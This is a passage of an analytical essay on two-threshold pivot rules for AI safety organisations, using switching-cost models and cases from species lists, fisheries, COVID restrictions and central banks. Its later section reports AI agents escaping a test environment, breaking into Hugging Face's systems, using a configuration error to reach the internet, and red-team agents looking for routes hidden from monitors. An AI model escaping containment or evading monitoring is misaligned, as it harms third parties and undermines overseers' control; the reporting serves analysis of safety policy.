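The loss from switching should be measured in time on the wrong plan, which is only partly wasted if that plan still does some good. Suppose the wrong plan achieves 60 per cent as much as the right one, and a switch wastes three months of the right plan's output. A year on the wrong plan then loses 0.4 years of the right plan's output, so a switch loses as much as 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 years on the wrong plan, or seven and a half months. This moves the thresholds from 82 and 18 to about 90 and 10. The closer the two plans are in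 value, the stronger the evidence should be before the organisation switches.

Some switching costs arise only when the switch is a mistake. A funder may lose little by moving its grants, but if the move is wrong, it may also lose its grantees' trust. The model can include this extra cost. If the switching cost is zero when the switch is right and three months when it is wrong, the best thresholds are about 76 and 24. Gapeev's model penalizes only false alarms, and the penalty can differ between the two directions.

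### When switching is never worthwhile

The formula for a permanent switch also shows when an organisation should never switch at all. Since p can't exceed 1, a permanent switch is worth at most 1/(2f + d). Switching is therefore pointless if

c ≥ 1/(2f + d)

In the example, this limit is 1/0.75 years, or 16 months. An organisation with a higher switching cost should stay on its current plan even if it is certain the plan is wrong, because the new plan's total expected advantage is less than the switching cost. That advantage shrinks over time as the chance that the world has flipped grows.

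Being able to switch back doesn't change this. Compared with making no further switches, each switch adds (2p − 1)/(2f + d) and subtracts c, wherever it comes in a sequence. So if no single switch can produce a net gain, no series of switches can either.

The limit depends heavily on how long each state lasts. It would rise to about 27 months if the world flipped every ten years instead of every four, and fall to less than 10 months if it flipped every two. An organisation that expects the evidence about timelines to reverse often has a strong reason to choose a plan that works tolerably well in both states and keep to it.

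### Noise in a probability and noise in a raw score

If switching is free, the best rule has a single threshold at 50 per cent. The organisation loses an average of 1 − p per year on the short-horizon plan and p per year on the long-horizon plan. Because it can switch at any moment without penalty, it only has to pick the plan with the smaller average loss at that moment, which is the short-horizon plan whenever p is above 50 per cent. This holds however noisy the data are, because p already reflects the noise.

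A properly calculated posterior probability already combines all the past readings, so it needs a gap between the thresholds only because switching is costly. A raw score also needs a gap because of noise. A single threshold on raw readings ignores everything before the latest one, and a gap makes up for some of this by making the choice of plan depend on earlier readings too. This is why thresholds of 54 and 46 on raw readings halved the time on the wrong plan in the earlier example with two regimes, even though switching cost nothing.

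When the thresholds are set on a posterior probability, noisier evidence narrows the best gap between them. If a switch loses three months, doubling the noise moves the thresholds from 82% and 18% to 73% and 27%, while halving it moves them to 90% and 10%. Waiting is useful because new evidence may settle the matter, but very noisy evidence settles little. As the noise grows, the best thresholds approach 59% and 41%, the break-even points for a permanent switch.

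A probability that staff estimate by judgement probably lies between these two cases. If it fails the test for excess movement, it contains errors that a correct calculation would have removed, and the gap has to cover those as well. But a three-month switching cost already requires a gap of 64 points, four times the width needed for errors of up to 8 points. An organisation with substantial switching costs will therefore seldom have to widen its gap for noise.

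### Unequal costs

Starting a plan and ending it rarely cost the same. An organisation may be able to start the short-horizon plan with a few contractors, but ending it might mean dismissing staff and breaking agreements with partners.

Economists have studied this problem in firms that enter and leave markets. Göcke and Matulaityte (2015), in *Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs*, begin with a firm that considers only the current period. It enters when the price exceeds its running cost plus the cost of entry, and leaves when the price falls below its running cost minus the cost of leaving. The gap between the two prices therefore equals the cost of entry plus the cost of leaving, which is also what the firm loses if it enters and later leaves.

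Dixit's 1989 model adds an uncertain future price, which firms take into account when they look further ahead. Suppose the running cost is £1 per unit per year, entry costs £4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5 per cent and the price varies by about 10 per cent a year. A firm that expected the price to stay constant would enter above £1.10, which covers the running cost and the interest on £4, and leave below £1. Solving Dixit's equations with these numbers gives £1.47 for entry and £0.77 for leaving.

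The firm keeps operating at a loss although leaving is free, because it would have to pay the £4 again if it left and the price recovered. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms, similarly, often wait until prices are well above average cost before they invest, and put up with operating losses for long periods before they quit.

For a two-way rule, the best thresholds depend more on the total cost of a round trip than on how that cost is split between the two directions. In Muravlev and colleagues' example, starting and ending a plan each cost three months. If starting cost nothing and ending cost six months, the best thresholds would move only from 82 and 18 to about 80 and 16. An organisation that can start a plan easily should still hesitate, since it will probably bear the cost of ending the plan later.

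The division matters much more if one of the costs is so large that switching in that direction is never worthwhile. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, worked out all the cases for a company that can advertise heavily or lightly. Heavy advertising costs more to run, but it raises customers' goodwill over time, which increases revenue. The best policy depends on how much more the company would earn by advertising heavily forever than by advertising lightly forever. This advantage rises with current goodwill but stays between a lower and an upper limit.

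An organisation could classify its own choice the same way. Suppose the value of a permanent short-horizon plan ranges from £2 million less than that of a permanent long-horizon plan, when the timeline signal is very low, to £3 million more, when it is very high.

| Cost of starting the short-horizon plan | Cost of ending it | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £1 million | Start when the signal is high, end when it is low |
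| £1 million | £2.5 million | Start when the signal is high, never end |
| £4 million | £1 million | End when the signal is low, never start again |
| £4 million | £2.5 million | Keep whichever plan is in place |

In the remaining case, the advantage is so low at every level of the signal that the organisation should end the short-horizon plan immediately and never return to it. A rule with an on threshold and no off threshold may therefore be a reasonable response to a plan that is very expensive to end. In the one-way cases, the company in the model still waits to switch until the advantage exceeds the cost by some margin.

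The advertising thresholds don't apply directly to AI safety. Xia and Yao's company can see its level of goodwill, and its choice of mode changes how goodwill develops. An AI safety organisation can't observe the state of the world directly, and its choice of plan has little effect on timelines. But one-way rules also arise in the hidden-state model. In Muravlev and colleagues' example, if starting the short-horizon plan still sets an organisation back three months, it should never end the plan once ending it would set it back about 19 months or more. This limit is higher than 16 months because an organisation that ends the plan loses only three months if it restarts.

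However, firms may quit quickly even when switching is costly. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a research project with an unpredictable outcome. As in Dixit's model, the firm is slow to invest. But it may abandon the project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Much of a safety organisation's work is research, so a low off threshold may not always be right for it.

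One mistake may also do more harm than the other. If a year on the long-horizon plan when timelines are short does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the best single threshold with free switching is 25 per cent, where the expected harms are equal (3 × 0.25 = 1 × 0.75). Switching costs then put the two thresholds on either side of 25 per cent instead of 50. *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations* (Bayraktar and Ludkovski, 2007) allows for such differences. In its model, the cost of a switch can depend on its direction and on the hidden state, and evidence arrives as separate news events instead of a continuous stream.

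When many organisations have their own thresholds, large swings in the evidence are especially wasteful. Göcke and Matulaityte show that losses across a market grow with the cube of the price swing. If firms' thresholds are evenly spread, a swing twice as wide takes about four times as many firms through a full cycle, and each loses twice as much on average. If funders' thresholds were also evenly spread, a scare about timelines that was twice as large and then reversed would waste about eight times as much. Göcke and Matulaityte also find that uncertainty reduces these losses, because it makes firms wait and so ignore small swings.

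### Jumps, small corrections and gradual change

So far the organisation has had only two plans to choose from. Most organisations can also divide their budget between the plans, and the best way to adjust the division depends on how the cost of a change grows with its size and speed. *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Optimal Tracking* (Cai, Rosenbaum and Tankov, 2015) studies how to follow a moving target when each adjustment has a cost. It distinguishes between a fixed cost per adjustment, a cost proportional to the adjustment's size, and a cost that depends on the speed of movement.

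Suppose the target is the ideal share of the budget for short-horizon work, and new evidence moves it up or down by about 20 percentage points a year. Being off target by a share x of the budget loses x² of each year's budget, so being 20 points off loses 4 per cent.

If every adjustment has the same fixed cost k, however large it is, the organisation should wait until it is b away from the target and then move all the way back. With v as the variance of the target's movement over a year, the target takes b²/v years on average to move that far. The average loss from being off target is b²/6, so

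total cost per year = b²/6 + k × v/b²

This is smallest when b is the fourth root of 6kv. If k is 2 per cent of the annual budget and v is 0.2², b is 26 points. The next table gives the results for the other two kinds of cost.

| Cost of a change | Best response | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 2% of the annual budget each time | Wait, then move to the target in one step | Adjust when 26 points off, about every 1.7 years |
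| Proportional: 5% of the money moved | Make small corrections at the edge of a band | Never be more than 11 points off |
| Rising with speed: 4% of the budget per year at 20 points a year, 16% at 40 | Move all the time, and faster when further away | Close half the distance every eight months |

With proportional costs, ten small moves cost the same as one large move of the same total size, so the organisation gains nothing by combining them. It also shouldn't move all the way back to the target. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner, 2016) explains that investors facing such costs should trade only enough to stay inside the band. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) contrasts this endless series of tiny trades with the few large ones that fixed costs produce.

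Nobody can make infinitely many tiny changes to a budget, but *Long-Term Average Impulse and Singular Control of a Growth Model* (2026) shows that small separate steps near the edge of the band can get arbitrarily close to the best result. An organisation could therefore move one position at a time and lose very little.

Many real changes have both a fixed and a proportional cost, such as a board review followed by severance pay for each person who leaves. The best policy then has four levels, according to *Optimal portfolio selection under vanishing fixed transaction costs* (2016). The two outer levels trigger a change, and the two inner levels mark where it should stop. The change stops short of the target because each step towards it costs the same but achieves less than the one before.

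The cost of growing an organisation often rises with the speed of growth. An organisation may be able to train two new researchers a year easily, but training ten at once would take up most of its senior staff's time. Such an organisation should start moving towards its target immediately but slowly, rather than wait for a threshold.

Organisations don't need to calculate these bands exactly. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) notes that the band is wide even when transaction costs are small, but does investors little harm because they lose very little from small departures from the ideal mix.

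### Running both plans at once

An organisation that can divide its budget may do better by running both plans all the time if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of a plan's budget achieves more than the second. Splitting has no advantage if results are proportional to spending. For example, if the short-horizon plan has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one, spending the full budget on it puts an expected 60 per cent of the budget on the right plan, compared with 50 per cent for an even split.

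Muravlev and colleagues' example shows how strongly returns have to diminish for a permanent even split to beat the best switching rule. With the best thresholds, the organisation loses 3.4 months a year, so it achieves about 72 per cent as much as one that is always on the right plan. The split does better if half the budget achieves more than 72 per cent of what the full budget would. If the organisation lost six months per switch instead of three, the figure would be 67 per cent. The comparison assumes that the wrong plan achieves nothing.

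If results grow with the square root of spending, half the budget achieves 71 per cent of what the full budget would. The even split then does almost as well as the best switching rule and needs no forecasts, thresholds or reorganisations. If results are proportional to spending, the even split achieves only 50 per cent and is no better than never switching.

The organisation can also adjust the split as the evidence changes. With square-root returns and no adjustment costs, the best share for the short-horizon plan is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This share is 50 per cent when p is 50 per cent, 69 per cent when p is 60 per cent and 95 per cent when p is 82 per cent. A mixture is therefore most valuable in the middle of the deadband, where a two-threshold rule would keep the organisation fully committed to one plan even though the evidence is nearly balanced.

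An organisation that can't adjust its budget so finely could treat an even split as a third plan. Bayraktar and Ludkovski's model works for any finite number of plans, with a separate cost for each switch between them. Moving from the long-horizon plan to the split, and later to the short-horizon plan, would let the organisation respond to moderate evidence without committing fully.

Switching is better than running both plans at once when a plan needs a minimum scale. Half a training programme may produce no researchers, and a small research team may be too slow to finish anything within two years. Running both plans also means paying for two sets of managers and specialists. If these overheads take 20 per cent of the budget, each plan gets 40 per cent and, with square-root returns, achieves 63 per cent of its full result. Switching achieves 72 per cent when a switch loses three months.

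## How public bodies have fared with separate entry and exit rules

The calculations so far assume that an organisation follows its rule exactly and never changes it. Public bodies have used similar rules to classify threatened species, manage fish stocks, time COVID-19 restrictions and guide interest rates. Some of these rules have two thresholds, while others have one and make switching harder in one direction or soon after the last switch.

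### The Red List's five-year wait

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. Its three categories for threatened species are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Assessors choose among them using numerical criteria such as population size, rate of decline and range, and meeting one criterion is enough. For example, a species with fewer than 250 mature individuals is at least Endangered.

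Under IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025), assessors should move a species to a higher-risk category without delay, but may move it to a lower one only if it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years. This rule has a single threshold, with a delay timer only on moves to a lower-risk category. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, has the same five-year wait.

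Such a timer prolongs false alarms, but IUCN lets assessors correct a mistaken classification immediately, provided they recheck the species against all the criteria. The five years also run from when the species stopped meeting the criteria, not from its last assessment, so a species that recovered six years ago can move down at its next assessment.

To use the exception for mistakes, assessors have to know whether the species has changed or only the data. IUCN illustrates the difference with an Endangered species whose estimated population rises from 150 to 400. If the known population grew to 350 and surveyors found another 50 animals elsewhere, the growth alone took the species past 250, so assessors record a genuine change. If the known population grew only to 200 and surveyors found another 200 animals in a stable group, the species had never been below 250, so assessors record the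 change as new information. A safety organisation needs to make the same distinction when its timeline signal jumps because METR has changed its tasks.

Moving a species to a higher threat category "without delay" can still take years, because assessors first need the data. Encounters with the Ethiopian bush-crow fell by 80 per cent between 1989 and 2003. IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, but dated the change in its status to between 1994 and 2000, at least five years earlier.

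Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025), a news article, describes a study of all 163,040 species assessed for the list. About 1,500 changed category between 2007 and 2024, and only 222 of them moved to a lower-risk one. According to Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have*, a summary by the research group behind the study, only about one assessed species in 1,000 has moved down because its population really improved. These figures don't show how many premature moves the five-year wait prevented, since more species may be declining than recovering.

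The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, moved from endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996, but its population soon fell by 90 per cent, and in 2008 it became critically endangered. After conservationists intervened again, it improved to near threatened in 2024. Mongabay reports researchers' concern that moving a species to a lower-risk category too early can end the work and funding it still needs. A longer wait might not solve the problem, because five good years under protection are weak evidence that a species will do well once protection ends.

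### Two biomass levels for fish stocks

US fisheries law comes closest to the two-threshold rule in the running example. Its signal is the biomass of a stock, which is a population of fish that regulators manage as a unit. The target is the biomass that supports the largest catch the stock can sustain year after year. Regulators declare a stock overfished when its biomass falls below a lower level, often half the target, and rebuilt only when its biomass reaches the target:

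overfished: biomass < ½ × target (for many stocks)

rebuilt: biomass ≥ target

Between the two levels, a stock's status depends on its history. Regulators class a stock at 70 per cent of its target biomass as "rebuilding" if it has a rebuilding plan and as "not overfished" if it doesn't. After declaring a stock overfished, they have two years to prepare a plan. The plan should rebuild the stock within ten years, unless the stock would need longer even without any fishing.

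These plans meant large cuts in catches. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, says two members of Congress asked for an outside study in 2010 amid concern about the effects on fishing communities. The council carried out the study and published it as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Fish Stock Rebuilding Plans in the United States* (2014). Its committee used the latest assessments to work out the true status of 55 stocks in the year before regulators declared each one overfished.

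| Status in the year before the declaration | Number of stocks |
|---|---|
| Below the overfished level | 35 |
| Between the two levels | 10 |
| Above the target | 10 |

By this standard, regulators had misclassified 20 of the 55 stocks, or 36 per cent. For ten of them, the error was larger than the deadband. One was Pacific hake, which regulators declared overfished in 2002 although later assessments put its biomass above the target. Where the overfished level is half the target, an error this large means that regulators' estimate of biomass relative to the target was less than half the correct value. By the earlier bounded-noise result, a twofold gap rules out switches caused by noise alone only if errors never multiply or divide the reading by more than about 1.4.

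The committee warned that the latest assessments might be wrong too. The 36 per cent is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of all assessments that were wrong. Regulators declare a stock overfished when its estimated biomass is low, so the stocks they declare overfished are more likely to have estimates that are too low. The 55 stocks exclude any that regulators had wrongly classed as healthy.

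Some errors lasted for years. In New England, several assessments in a row overestimated the size of certain fish stocks, and each update lowered the earlier estimates. Regulators therefore set catch limits too high. Waiting for a second assessment wouldn't have solved this, because the second was likely to be wrong in the same direction. Scientists sometimes lowered the estimates by hand to compensate.

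The rule did get regulators to act. *Fishery Stock Status Updates*, from NOAA Fisheries, the agency that manages US fisheries, distinguishes an overfished stock, whose population is too small, from overfishing, an annual catch rate that is too high. Of the 55 stocks, 36 were undergoing overfishing around the time regulators declared them overfished, 25 were three years later, and 15 were by the latest assessments. For most of these stocks, fishing pressure had been rising and biomass falling until the declaration forced a change. However, the committee had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell how much would have changed without a rebuilding plan.

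Biomass responded more slowly. Of the 35 stocks that really had been below the overfished level, ten had recovered to the target by the latest assessment, five were between the two levels, and 20 were still overfished. The recoveries took 5 to 13 years.

Only four of the 85 stocks that regulators declared overfished after 1997 became overfished again after being declared rebuilt. Bering Sea Tanner crab switched status most often. Regulators declared it overfished in 1999, rebuilt in 2007, overfished again in 2010 and rebuilt again in late 2012.

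The ten-year limit created another threshold, with the perverse effect that a more depleted stock could get much less protection. The committee gives the example of a slow-breeding stock at about 12 per cent of its target, which could just recover within ten years if all fishing stopped, so the fishery would effectively have to close. At 10 per cent of the target, the stock would need more than ten years even without fishing, so the plan could take more than 28 years. Fishing could then continue at up to 80 per cent of the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch.

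The committee concluded that regulators had a fairly high chance of misclassifying a stock, and that a smoother response would be more robust. Australia, for instance, reduces fishing gradually as biomass falls below the target. A small error then changes the catch slightly instead of determining whether a stock needs a rebuilding plan. Similarly, as suggested earlier, an organisation could adjust its budget shares gradually instead of switching plans.

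In 2016 the government revised its guidelines but kept the two biomass levels. Until then, regulators kept every rebuilding plan in force until the stock reached its target, even if new data showed the stock had never been overfished. The revised guidelines (Federal Register, 2016) let them drop a plan if the stock wasn't overfished in the year it was declared overfished or in any year since. This resembles IUCN's exception for mistakes, but it came almost twenty years after the first declarations.

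The revision also lets regulators use up to three years of data to decide whether overfishing has occurred, because the latest year's estimate of the fishing rate is often the least certain. But they can't use those data to justify a higher catch limit for the following year.

The government received more than 102,000 comments on its proposals, many of them form letters. The fishing industry and the regional councils that manage fisheries generally supported more flexibility, while environmental groups generally opposed the changes, which they said would reverse recent successes. Dropping plans for misclassified stocks corrects an error but also helps an industry that wants to catch more fish, so the technical reasons for the revision are hard to separate from the political ones.

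The record since then is mixed. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* counts 51 stocks rebuilt since 2000. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Ocean Conservancy, puts the total a year later at 52, with 42 stocks still overfished. It cites a government analysis in which 65 per cent of stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates. The rebuilt total also overstates how many stocks recovered. Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters* notes that one of the two stocks added in an earlier year counted as rebuilt because its reference points, the levels regulators compare it with, had changed.

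### On and off triggers for COVID-19 restrictions

In Report 9 (March 2020), the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team simulated a two-threshold rule for restrictions in Great Britain. Social distancing and, in some versions, school closures would start when the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passed a threshold of between 60 and 400. They would end when the number fell to 25, 50 or 75 per cent of that threshold. In one example, restrictions started at 100 cases, ended at 50 and were in force about two-thirds of the time.

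A lower off threshold made each period of restrictions longer, but didn't change the total share of time they were in force. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that cases grow at a rate g without restrictions and shrink at a rate d with them. To rise from the off threshold L to the on threshold U takes log(U/L)/g weeks, and to fall back takes log(U/L)/d weeks. The gap between the thresholds cancels out:

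share of time in force = (1/d) / (1/g + 1/d) = g/(g + d)

If cases grow twice as fast as they shrink, restrictions are in force two-thirds of the time, whatever the gap between the entry and exit thresholds. This holds because restrictions bring cases down, whereas an organisation's choice of plan has little effect on AI timelines.

The on threshold mattered much more than the off threshold. The table shows the results when each infected person initially infects 2.4 others and restrictions end at 25 per cent of the on threshold. The policy combined social distancing and school closures with isolation of cases and household quarantine.

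| On threshold (weekly intensive care cases) | Deaths over two years | Peak intensive care beds needed | Time restrictions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Lowering the on threshold from 400 to 60 prevented more than three-quarters of the deaths and increased the share of time under restrictions by only seven percentage points. Acting early helped partly because restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital cases. By the time the number of patients reaches the threshold, many more people are already infected.

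Austin, Texas, used a related scheme. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, first studied using hospital admissions to trigger temporary stay-at-home orders. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, expanded the scheme to four stages, based on the seven-day average of new daily COVID-19 admissions. In the October 2020 version, the city would enter the yellow stage when that average rose above 10, orange above 20 and red, the strictest, above 120.

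Each of these thresholds applied in both directions, so the scheme had no deadband. To limit rapid switching, it relied on the seven-day average and, in the model, a minimum stay of 14 days in each stage. Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep restrictions as light as possible while giving at least a 95 per cent chance that the area's 331 intensive care beds would be enough. They then simulated other rules under the same conditions.

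| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| A similar rule with two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| France's thresholds, based on intensive care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Thresholds from Harvard, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

Without the middle stages, a rule with only two stages needed about nine weeks in the strictest one instead of two. This supports the earlier suggestion to add an even split as a third plan. France's thresholds performed worse than Austin's on both metrics. Intensive care beds fill up well after infections start to rise, so the strictest measures came too late to prevent many of the surges.

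Austin began using the system in May 2020 and was still using it to guide policy a year later. Intensive care capacity fell during that time, and the trigger levels were lowered to match, though the new levels were announced late. The city was in the red stage for about seven weeks, from late December 2020 to early February 2021. In the October simulations, the median time in the red stage was two weeks, and 90 per cent of runs had 16 days or fewer. The lower triggers may explain part of the difference.

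Yang and colleagues designed the scheme and wrote the paper with city officials, so it isn't an independent evaluation. The state's reopening orders also limited what the city could do, whatever the signal showed.

### Unemployment thresholds for interest rates

In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, subject to conditions about inflation. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it wouldn't raise rates at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent, with exceptions for inflation and financial stability.

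Unemployment fell much faster than either bank expected.

| Central bank | Threshold | Unemployment when announced | Expected to reach threshold | Passed threshold | First rate rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 6.5% | 7.7% | around mid-2015 | April 2014 | December 2015 |
| Bank of England | 7% | 7.8% | around mid-2016 | early 2014 | November 2017 |

Neither bank raised rates when unemployment passed the threshold. In December 2013 the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates near zero until well after that point, and in March 2014 it dropped the threshold. The Bank of England replaced its threshold in February 2014 with broader guidance about spare capacity, meaning the economy's unused workers and equipment. Both banks had said from the start that reaching the threshold wouldn't automatically trigger a rise, so they hadn't broken their promises, but the thresholds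 were a poor guide to when rates would rise.

Unemployment really had fallen, so the problem wasn't a stray reading. In Britain, output per worker grew less than the Bank had expected, so a modest recovery created more jobs than the Bank had forecast. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because people had stopped looking for work. In both countries, the unemployment rate had become a less reliable measure of how much room the economy had to grow without causing inflation.

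A wider gap or a longer wait wouldn't have corrected this. The banks' promises also included a threshold for leaving low rates but none for returning to them. The Bank of England's next rate change, in August 2016, was a cut.

### Noise, wrong models and politics

The rules that lasted longest still needed a way to correct mistakes.

| Rule | What happened to it | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
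| Red List | Five-year wait still in force | – |
| US fisheries | Both biomass levels kept, with an exit for misclassified stocks added | Errors in stock assessments |
| Austin's alert stages | Trigger levels lowered | Less intensive care capacity |
| Central banks' guidance | Thresholds dropped after about six and fifteen months | Wrong model of unemployment |

Errors in the signal caused most trouble in fisheries. The deadband was too narrow to absorb some of these errors, and regulators had no way to cancel a plan based on a mistake. The central banks' readings were accurate enough, but their forecasts were wrong and the signal no longer meant what the banks had assumed. In Austin, the same number of admissions had become more dangerous because there were fewer beds.

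Politics affected the rules but was not the main cause of any of these changes. It led to the review of fisheries plans and limited what Austin could do. It is also harder to detect than noise, because officials who give in to political pressure can usually give a technical reason for their decisions.

These four cases can show that a particular failure is possible, for example that errors in a real signal can be larger than the deadband. They can't show how often such rules fail, because they were chosen for being well documented, and bodies that quietly abandoned a rule or never wrote one down leave less evidence. They also can't show that separate entry and exit rules work better than a single threshold or case-by-case judgement, because none of these bodies tested the alternatives side by side.

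A safety organisation's position is closer to the central banks' than to the fisheries regulators'. The National Research Council could estimate how often the regulators were wrong because the regulators had applied the same rule to dozens of fish stocks. An organisation with one timeline signal and one choice between plans may switch only a few times in a decade, too few to estimate its error rate. It will probably have to judge its rule by reviewing the reasons for each switch.

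## Writing a pivot rule for a safety organisation or funder

A pivot rule sets out in advance which evidence will make an organisation change strategy and which will make it change back. The closest published precedents are AI companies' safety policies, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### What AI companies have committed to

Most of these policies consist of if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, explains how a company writes one. The company first asks which capabilities it would be unprepared to handle today, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold for each capability and lists the protections against misuse and theft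 that a model above the threshold would need. If those protections aren't ready in time, the company stops developing more capable models until they are.

Painter likes these commitments partly because people who disagree about timelines can accept the same one. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away doesn't expect any model to reach the threshold soon, so they lose little by agreeing to the commitment. A pivot rule could settle arguments among staff in the same way, because they would agree on which events should change the plan before they knew whether those events would happen.

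METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the company would stop releasing a model, and eight state when it would stop developing one. A condition for removing safeguards isn't among the nine elements that METR lists as shared by many of the policies, although an individual policy may contain one.

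OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds that each add requirements as capability rises, rather than an on threshold and an off threshold. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

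It makes sense to have no off threshold for capability. A model that can help someone build a weapon is unlikely to lose that ability, so capability would rarely fall far enough to cross one. A halt in development ends when the safeguards are good enough, so the return condition is only as clear as the test for that.

Painter also describes an escape clause for a company that believes other developers' models already make a catastrophe possible and that its own restraint would only make things worse. The company could then continue past its threshold while warning the authorities and the public. Some policies have similar language, but Painter thinks companies' obligations in that situation still need working out. The clause is also a return condition, but a company can meet it while the danger is growing.

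### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, this incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

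The if-then commitment seems to have affected OpenAI's decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. OpenAI acted on evidence that Astra might be above the threshold, before it was sure. In effect, that lowers the on threshold, which makes sense when acting late could do far more harm than a false alarm.

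The next pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The model reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. An outsider couldn't have used this condition to predict the restart or to check whether it was justified.

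OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed those flaws. OpenAI also reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

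That result is much closer to a usable return condition than "when we are confident". If OpenAI had published the test at the start of the pause, outsiders could have judged the restart by it. But OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

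Training also didn't return to its earlier state after the pause ended. Under one of the restrictions that came out of the pause, OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and it plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those improvements, so the restriction has no clear end.

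OpenAI has a much more precise rule for individual alerts. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This works like a delay timer with a default, since staff know what to do if the evidence is still unclear when time runs out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes a similar default for whole training runs, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing a run.

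By early December 2026, OpenAI had no general pause in force. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before going to outside users. In September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

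Two announcements in late November came closer to including a return condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on a capability limit for their models and on what they must demonstrate before passing it. No company has agreed to this. One measure of capability he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that companies use different test data, and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing this measure.

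Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by then, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company hasn't defined "satisfied", but because it set a date, it at least has to decide again in January.

### How nonprofits and funders have changed strategy

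Safety nonprofits have changed strategy too. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In April 2025 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, said it would focus on helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), partly because such AI might arrive by 2030.

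A timeline signal alone would only partly capture these decisions. MIRI's choice also depended on how quickly research was advancing, so longer timelines alone might not reverse it. Some changes have little to do with timelines. For example, the funder Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it set out to work with more donors.

No well-known pivot rule from a safety nonprofit or funder includes a condition for changing back, though some of these organisations may have a private rule that does.

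### A rule for the running example

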